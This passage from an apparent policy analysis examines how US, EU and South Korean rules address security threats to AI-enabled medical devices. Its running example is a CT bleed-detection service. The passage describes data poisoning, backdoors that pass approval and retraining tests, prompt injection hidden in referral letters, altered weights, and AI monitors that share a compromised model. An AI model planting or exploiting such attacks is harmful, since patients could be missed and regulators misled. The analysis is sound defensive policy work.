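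Three of these (overfitting, bias and drift) usually happen without an attacker. Including them makes sense because a manufacturer that sees accuracy fall has to consider tampering as a possible cause, along with a new scanner or a change in the patient population. Prompt injection is not on the list, though a reviewer might treat it as a kind of evasion.

The draft recommends that manufacturers extend their ordinary security evidence to these threats. This evidence would include penetration tests, tests with malformed inputs, an explanation of how the design handles AI-specific attacks, and a description of the controls that prevent data leakage. Elsewhere the draft recommends that manufacturers document where the training and test data came from, how they kept the two separate, how well the model works for different groups of patients, and how they will monitor it. For the CT service, those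 records could help trace a contractor's false labels, but none of the recommended evidence would reliably reveal a backdoor.

Two associations of device manufacturers objected that the FDA's draft is too broad, saying it was written for complex products and neglected simpler ones, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Their objection has some merit, given how broadly the draft defines a model, but simple models can also be easy to fool.

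The draft was still not final at the start of December 2026. FDA had put it on its B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* explains that the agency publishes documents on this list if resources permit. The draft moved up in priority on 1 October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

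That makes a final version in 2027 likely but not certain. The device centre dropped four documents from its priority list in fiscal 2025. Its longer record is better. It acted within three years on 106 of the 118 drafts it issued between fiscal 2016 and 2022, although "acted" can also mean withdrawing a draft or reopening it for comment.

### Preapproved changes to a model

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe future changes and get them authorized along with the device. If a later change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, the manufacturer doesn't have to make a new submission. Congress allowed such plans in 2022. The FDA's August 2025 guidance recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device list the changes, assess their risks, and explain how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain, test and release each version.

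In its plan, the CT manufacturer might propose to retrain the model every six months on scans from the same types of scanner, and to release the new version if it flags at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed test set. If someone has poisoned the new scans to plant a backdoor, the new version could still flag 97% of those bleeds and go to all 100 hospitals without another FDA review.

A new submission would probably do little to fix this apparent weakness, because FDA reviewers mainly study the manufacturer's evidence, and the evidence for a model with a backdoor looks normal. Writing security into the change plan would be a better safeguard. For example, the plan could require a second specialist to check the labels on new scans. The provision allowing change plans sets no security test of its own, but it lets the FDA require performance standards, labelling, and notification when the device doesn't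 work as intended. The duties under section 524B still apply to a cyber device as its model changes.

A plan can also help after an attack. An ordinary security patch fixes a vulnerability without changing the model's outputs, so it usually needs no new submission. Retraining a poisoned model on clean data changes every weight and perhaps the model's accuracy, so it is less clear that retraining counts as a patch. A manufacturer whose plan covers retraining could release the retrained model once it passes the agreed tests. Without a plan, the manufacturer might have to submit a new 510(k), for which the FDA's review target is 90 days. In the meantime, it would have to return to an older version or switch the service off.

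### The discussion paper on generative AI

None of these documents fully covers a device that produces free text and depends on another company's model. The FDA raised the subject in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which contains 26 questions for the public. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper proposes no policy and does not settle whether the agency would need new legal powers.

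The paper would rate the risk of each function on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, for which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care.
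3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts alone.

The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke ranks above prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection, even with similar supervision. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on adjusting background insulin also ranks high, although the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a function's rating. The FDA is considering a higher rating for measurements because users often cannot check them.

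This scheme fits the evidence on human review because the rating rises when nobody can catch an error or check an output. However, it rates the harm from a wrong answer regardless of its cause, and neither axis measures how many patients depend on the same model. Two apps that give identical insulin advice would get the same rating even if one had 500 users and the other had 5 million.

Security appears mainly in the proposed tests. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten areas for testing, one of which is whether a device stays within its permitted role. Testers would try prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off topic. A device that refused too many reasonable requests would also fail, because a manufacturer could otherwise pass by making its product useless. For agents, the tests would also check whether the software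 detects errors in its tools and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

Such tests could catch a product that follows instructions hidden in a referral letter, if the testers put instructions in letters as well as in the user's messages.

### Foundation models from other companies

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. This makes sense for ordinary errors, because two manufacturers can give the same model different instructions and filters. It works less well against a compromised model, because manufacturers that share the model could each test their own product thoroughly without being able to inspect the model's weights.

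As a remedy, the FDA has suggested that the model's owner send it a confidential file, which device manufacturers could refer to in their submissions without seeing it. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the origin of the training data, known failures, safeguards, promised notice of updates and the availability of audit logs. Submitting the file would not authorize the model for medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe.

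The FDA might also learn from these files which devices depend on the same model, something no hospital can see today. But submitting them would be voluntary, and the discussion paper acknowledges that model companies have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that earns little from medicine might prefer not to reveal its training data.

The paper also covers changes by the model's owner, and Arnold & Porter describe a range of possible responses, from keeping an internal record to getting FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Prior authorization would be hard to apply to a model that its owner updates for all customers at once, unless the owner kept the old version running. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed version and notice of changes. In 2024 it also asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test, similar to the daily test with known scans, would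 be enough to catch an unannounced change.

The most contested idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues that a study before release describes one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted, and that early studies can bankrupt a small company. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority.

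For security, replacing some checks before release with monitoring afterward is worthwhile only against some attacks. Monitoring can reveal that someone altered a model after release, which a study done before release cannot. It is a poor substitute for checking training data, because a backdoor affects too few patients to show up in averages. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. If the monitor used the same foundation model as the device, a compromise of that model could cause the device to give a wrong answer and the monitor to approve it.

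### More than 500 comments

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, AI model companies and health systems, supports rating risk on the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples. It argues that without them, two manufacturers could rate similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard.

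The Chamber also wants the requirements to rise gradually as outputs become more directive. If a slightly more directive sentence required a much larger study, a manufacturer might reword its output rather than reduce the risk. For example, an app could replace "take two more units" with "people in your situation often take two more units", and the patient would probably take the same dose. The Chamber opposes treating every product for patients as riskier, because information to discuss at a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a drug today.

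Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals think technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for poisoned data and altered weights, which hospitals cannot inspect, but weaker for stolen passwords and agents with too many permissions, since hospitals manage passwords and permissions. The company that sells the device may also be different from the one that developed the foundation model, and may know little more about the model than the hospital does.

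Responses to an earlier consultation on AI-enabled devices in use divided along similar lines. Patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said that reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. The companies considered the quality-system rules sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules require manufacturers to investigate complaints and correct faults, but they depend on somebody noticing a fault, and people rarely recognize a missed bleed as a device fault.

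The discussion paper also raises the possibility that independent organisations could run some of the tests. RAPS reported that AdvaMed, the largest association of device manufacturers, had already warned that outside laboratories might duplicate the FDA's work and misjudge products they did not understand. However, an outside laboratory would have one security advantage, because an intruder who altered both the training and test data at the manufacturer could not alter scans that the laboratory kept to itself.

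### Who reports a compromised model

Suppose the CT manufacturer built its model on one that it licensed from another company. That company discovers that an intruder altered the weights before delivery. US device law spreads the duty to report unevenly:

| Who | What triggers a report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Its contract, if it says so | CT manufacturer | As agreed |
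| CT manufacturer | A death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| CT manufacturer | A correction made to reduce a risk to health | FDA | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |

The model company supplies a component rather than a finished device, so the FDA's reporting rules generally don't apply to it. If its contract doesn't require a warning either, the CT manufacturer may not get one. Even if the manufacturer finds out, device law doesn't require it to warn competitors that licensed the same model.

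The manufacturer's duty to report is somewhat wider than Jung and Son's emphasis on patient harm suggests. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. A model that had begun to miss half of all bleeds would surely meet that test. A backdoor that had never been triggered is a harder case, because the manufacturer could argue that the service was still working as intended.

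Replacing the model would then be the more likely reason for a report, since it is a correction that reduces a risk to health. But under the 2016 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rule if no death or serious injury has occurred, the manufacturer meets the 30-day and 60-day targets, and it takes part in an organisation that shares information about threats. The agency wrote this policy to encourage quick fixes for software flaws. It is uncertain whether the FDA would apply it to a model that an intruder had altered.

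Privacy law separately requires a cloud provider that stores patients' records for the CT service to tell its customer about security incidents, including unauthorized changes to those records. This requirement would cover a scan altered in the cloud, but not model weights that someone changed at the model company before any patient's scan arrived.

### What falls outside

The largest gap in regulation is cloud providers and model companies, which the FDA can oversee only indirectly, by asking device manufacturers for evidence about the services they use. A large manufacturer may be able to get that evidence through its contracts. A small one that rents from Microsoft or Amazon probably has to accept whatever documents they offer.

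Section 524B does not cover software that is not legally a device. Hall Render points out that agents for documentation, patient outreach and care coordination may fall into this group, while an agent that controls another medical device could be regulated. A false entry from an unregulated note-writing agent could therefore reach a regulated device through the patient's record. Covington notes that the discussion paper does not explain which generative functions are devices.

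Sources disagree on how many generative devices have been authorized. The Congressional Research Service found none in June 2026, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model. They may define "generative device" differently. Innolitics itself says that UpDoc's conversation runs on top of a fixed protocol, so the language model does not decide the treatment.

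Devices exempt from premarket review are another gap, because the duties in section 524B fall on manufacturers that make a submission. The petition that the FDA rejected in September would have exempted four kinds of radiology AI. If the exemption had covered the CT service, the manufacturer could have sold it without a 510(k), and no FDA reviewer would have examined its threat model, component list or security tests beforehand. The rules on quality, injury reports and recalls would still have applied, but they mostly take effect after something has gone wrong.

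Closing these gaps might require new legislation. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA list the changes to the law it would need to oversee AI-enabled devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor these devices after sale. Some say the FDA's current powers are enough.

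## What the European Union, South Korea and others require

The European Union has a binding law that lists attacks on trained models and requires manufacturers to protect against them, which the United States still lacks. The list is in Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and includes data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. But in July 2026 lawmakers postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028, and a reform now before the European Parliament could remove most of them before then. South Korea has concentrated instead on incident reporting, and its manufacturers must report a hacked device even if no patient is harmed.

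### Security as a part of safety

Most AI-enabled devices sold in the EU fall under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and laboratory tests fall under a separate regulation. Jung and Son trace the security duties to a few lines in the general safety requirements, since neither regulation has a chapter on cybersecurity. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and must state which security measures a hospital's network needs. For most devices, a notified body (a private company that a government has approved for the task) checks compliance before sale.

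"State of the art" changes as knowledge does, so a notified body could already ask the CT manufacturer how it guards against poisoned scans. The regulation doesn't oblige it to ask, though, and the manufacturer may miss the threat when it assesses risk in the usual way. Under the standard ISO 14971, the manufacturer lists the ways its device could injure someone, estimates how likely and how severe each injury is, and reduces the risks that are too high. This works for an intruder who raises the cut-off, because missed bleeds injure patients. But copying the weights injures nobody directly, so the manufacturer may leave it off the list, although it makes later attacks easier. Jung and Son argue that threats to AI can be left out of the assessment in this way and be noticed only after the device is on sale, if at all.

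The manufacturer must also show that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risks. *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* (Freyer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 regulations, standards and guidance documents relevant to seven jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea. Most acknowledged security risks, but none offered a complete method for weighing them against a device's benefits.

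A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the CT manufacturer fears an attack that would make the model miss half of all bleeds for a month. Its 100 hospitals see about 3,000 bleeds a month, so the attack would cause roughly 1,400 extra misses. If the chance of such an attack is 10% a year, the expected harm is about 140 extra misses a year, which is enough to weigh against the device's benefits. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is between one and two extra misses a year, compared with the 1,080 or so that already occur without any attack. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, and a manufacturer has an incentive to prefer the lower one.

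### What Article 15 adds

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures against several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples, or inputs designed to make the model err
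- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself

The main change for the CT manufacturer would be that it could no longer leave out these attacks on the grounds that its risk assessment never mentioned them. Model poisoning is perhaps the most useful entry on the list, since it covers a backdoor in a model that the manufacturer downloaded and built on. Hidden text in a referral letter is plainly an input designed to make a model err, so the list covers it without naming prompt injection.

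However, Article 15 doesn't say how many altered scans a model must resist, or how much everyday accuracy a manufacturer should give up for that resistance. One of the models tested by Mouton and colleagues lost about 12 percentage points this way. European standards bodies are supposed to work out such details, but they are behind schedule. Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives the missing standards and guidelines as a key reason for the delay.

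### When the duties start, and under which law

The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It moved the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A device counts as high-risk if its AI is the product itself or a safety component, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. The main exceptions are some products in Class I, the lowest risk class.

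| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect |
| Early 2027 | The European Parliament aims to vote on the reform of device law |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product law together |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which duplicate duties to limit |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device assessors to apply for approval under the AI Act |
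| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 starts to apply to medical devices |

Many devices will remain exempt after the deadline in the table. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold or put into use at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a significant design change ends this exemption.

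That could discourage manufacturers from improving security. A manufacturer that hardens its model through adversarial training changes every weight. If regulators treated this as a significant change, the manufacturer would have to meet all the high-risk duties, while a competitor that left a vulnerable model alone would not.

As things stand, both device law and the AI Act will govern these products. Industry associations wanted the AI requirements to apply to manufacturers only through device law, and the European Parliament proposed something similar, but the final compromise did this only for machinery. The Commission can still limit duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 15, where device law gives equal or better protection. That would be hard to show for Article 15 today, because the device regulation never mentions poisoned data or altered inputs.

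The answer may soon change because in December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a broader reform of device law. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026), the reform aims to make device law the primary framework, with a single review by a notified body. The AI Act would then apply to devices only to a limited extent, and the Commission would be able to add AI-specific requirements to device law.

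Several governments support this, according to the Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*. Some want to add to the proposed powers, and in June the governments had not yet agreed how much of the EU's cybersecurity law to bring into device law. The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament and the governments still have to agree, so manufacturers can't yet know which version they will face in 2028.

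The same reform would move some software into lower risk classes. Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026) explains that software whose errors could directly cause death would stay in the higher classes. The CT service would probably stay there too. But under the current AI Act, a tool that dropped to a class without outside assessment would also stop being high-risk, so Article 15 would no longer apply to it.

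### Rules for the cloud and the foundation model

EU law applies to the shared service more directly than US device law does. NIS2, a directive that member states put into national law, covers organisations that society depends on, including hospitals, cloud providers and larger device manufacturers. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers. They must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours.

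So the cloud provider that rents computers to the CT manufacturer has its own security duties. But NIS2 mainly covers keeping services secure and running, and the provider doesn't have to check whether the manufacturer's model still finds bleeds. Jung and Son add that EU device guidance refers to NIS2 without adding its requirements to the device rules. A manufacturer could therefore have separate teams for NIS2 and device safety, with little contact between them.

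The AI Act has separate duties for foundation models, which it calls "general-purpose" models, and these duties already apply. Owners must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Owners of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. This supervision could catch a backdoor in a model used by three competing manufacturers, but it would probably not cover a model built only to read scans, even if thousands of hospitals used it.

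The AI Office supervises the general-purpose model but not a medical device built on it. Cuatrecasas lists products under EU product-safety law among the exceptions to the Office's sole authority over AI systems. If an owner reported tampering to the AI Office, somebody would still have to find out which devices used the model and tell the national device regulators.

From August 2028, the AI Act should also make it easier for a manufacturer to learn what it has bought. The manufacturer and its model supplier must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the manufacturer needs to comply. In the US example, the CT manufacturer might never hear about altered weights because no contract required a warning. Under EU law it would at least have a right to negotiate an agreement, though the Act doesn't expressly require notice of a break-in. Suppliers of free,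 open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The exemption seems to cover MONAI, the imaging library with the unsafe file-loading code.

### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had issued two relevant guidelines by early 2025. The one on device cybersecurity contains a checklist, largely based on principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum and on two engineering standards. Manufacturers have to address six areas:

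- identification and authentication
- control over use
- system integrity
- confidentiality of data
- timely response to events
- availability of resources

A manufacturer that thinks a checklist item doesn't apply must justify leaving it out. The guideline introduces the term "AI security", but Jung and Son found that this amounts to a general instruction to add requirements or choose suitable ones from the checklist. The guideline has no instructions for dealing with a poisoned dataset.

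The other guideline, from January 2025, covers generative AI devices. The United States and the EU have no equivalent yet. Its examples of hazards include invented facts, inconsistent answers, biased or drifting data, overconfident users and systems that change as they learn. Nearly all of these can happen without an attacker. For security, it refers manufacturers to the first guideline and recommends that they identify threats specific to generative AI themselves. A careful manufacturer would include prompt injection, but others could submit a long analysis of hallucinations with very little about attacks.

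South Korea's rules on incidents are stricter. Its Digital Medical Products Act requires manufacturers to report electronic intrusions to the ministry, health care providers and users. The act defines an electronic intrusion as any act, such as hacking or a computer virus, that affects a digital device's safety, efficacy or performance. A ministry notice of April 2025 also requires manufacturers to document their security monitoring, file checks and AI-specific protections, and to prepare a software bill of materials.

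Jung and Son expect practice to fall short of such broad duties. Incidents that don't originate in the device itself also go to a different body, the Korea Internet & Security Agency. If someone broke into the cloud provider's systems and altered the CT model, the manufacturer might reasonably wonder which rule applied. Reporting to both bodies would be safest.

### How a silent compromise could go unreported

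Jung and Son compared ten laws, regulations and guidance documents available by March 2026: two from South Korea, four from the United States and four from the EU. All three jurisdictions aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of devices, but they differ much more in what happens after an incident. Safety reports go to device regulators and mostly depend on harm to patients, while software flaws, data breaches and near misses go to cybersecurity agencies. The study covers only documents, so it doesn't measure how many incidents are lost between the two reporting systems, and it includes no interviews with people who handle such reports.

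In the EU, an incident can be serious even if it harmed no one, because the definition includes incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. Even so, a compromised CT service could go unreported. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to install a model that misses 10% of bleeds instead of 3%. The service doesn't flag one patient's scan, which waits an hour in the queue, and the patient gets worse. The hospital investigates and finds the missed flag. But the manufacturer has always said that the service misses a few bleeds, and a radiologist did eventually read the scan, so the hospital records a delayed reading and closes the case.

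In March, the manufacturer notices that the weights file doesn't match the approved version and restores the right one. It now knows about the intrusion but has no complaints from hospitals. It could argue that the altered model was unlikely to cause serious harm, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway and only the order of the queue changed. That argument is weak for brain bleeds, where an hour's delay can matter a great deal. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether the argument holds, and reporting the incident would be bad for its business.

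| What the manufacturer knows | EU device regulator | EU cybersecurity authority (NIS2) | South Korean ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, though more bleeds are going unflagged | No report | No report | No report |
| Someone altered the model, but no injury is known | Report if it might have led to serious harm | Report if the manufacturer is covered and the incident is significant | Report as an intrusion |
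| A flaw would have let someone alter the model, but nobody seems to have used it | Usually no incident report | Usually voluntary | Probably no intrusion report |

Korea's rule makes the biggest difference in the middle row, where the manufacturer no longer has to decide whether a patient might have come to harm. It doesn't help in the first row, because no reporting rule works until somebody notices the problem. For the same reason, the EU rule that manufacturers must report a significant rise in the number of less serious incidents doesn't help there either.

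In June 2019 the FDA and Medtronic recommended replacing certain older MiniMed insulin pumps because of a wireless flaw, although no injury had been confirmed. Jung and Son use this case to show that a flaw can matter before it harms a patient. It also shows that the existing system can respond to a known flaw in a pump. A poisoned model is harder to deal with, because there may be no publicly known flaw to respond to.

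The proposed reform of EU device law would close part of the gap. Manufacturers would have 30 days to report any flaw that attackers were actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a device's security, whether or not it threatened a patient. Osborne Clarke explain that the reports would go through the EU's device database to national cyber-response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The software company ICS says the present gap exists because medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. That act gives the maker of an internet-connected doorbell 24 hours to give an early warning of an exploited flaw, so 30 days seems long for a device that sorts emergency patients.

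The new duty would fit the January intrusion well, but would be a weaker fit for a labelling contractor who deliberately marks bleeds as normal, because the contractor doesn't have to exploit any software flaw and the false labels may look like ordinary mistakes.

Jung and Son suggest that hospitals set up committees of doctors, engineers and security staff. A committee would report security events to the cybersecurity agency and work with the manufacturer to report any behaviour outside the limits agreed for the device. In the CT example, a committee might have linked the patient's delay to a wider fall in the number of flags. But the reports would be voluntary, and a small hospital would struggle to staff a committee.

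### The dispute over delay

Manufacturers have a reasonable case for waiting. Without standards, a company can't be sure what evidence of protection against poisoning will satisfy a notified body, and two notified bodies could ask for different tests. Some assessors also still need approval under the AI Act. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry association MedTech Europe, calls the later date a "pragmatic necessity". It says the association's preferred arrangement would keep the safeguards on human oversight, robustness, data and logging, and have the specialised device assessors check them. A small manufacturer would then prepare for one review and could spend the savings on security, though it would not have to.

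Critics worry that the move to device law will weaken the safeguards. Stephen Gilbert, one of Freyer's co-authors, told Medical Device Network that some of the AI Act's requirements for devices, mainly those on human oversight and transparency, are important and shouldn't be left in "prolonged hiatus". He was unsure how, when or even whether device law would take over all of the requirements. On the day of the committee vote, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, and MedTech Europe's members would save money without them.

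The complaint about duplication is only partly convincing. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer can already add the AI risks to its existing risk file and quality system instead of creating new ones. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the high-risk requirements address dangers specific to AI, including attacks by third parties, and complement product law "without duplicating" it. That is a fair description of Article 15. The device regulation requires secure software in general, which a manufacturer can provide without considering whether someone has mislabelled its scans.

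An extra year probably does little harm where nobody has a good test, as with backdoors planted before approval, but it does more harm where the protection is cheap and well understood. A manufacturer could start keeping records of who labelled each scan, and logs that let it rerun old cases, without waiting for a standard on adversarial inputs. If it doesn't keep these records in 2027, it won't be able to recreate them in 2029.

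The grace period and the reform of device law could matter more than the year itself. When lawmakers moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements, they ordered the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer much of the critics' objection and still give manufacturers their single review. Without one, Article 15 could stop applying to devices before a replacement is in place.
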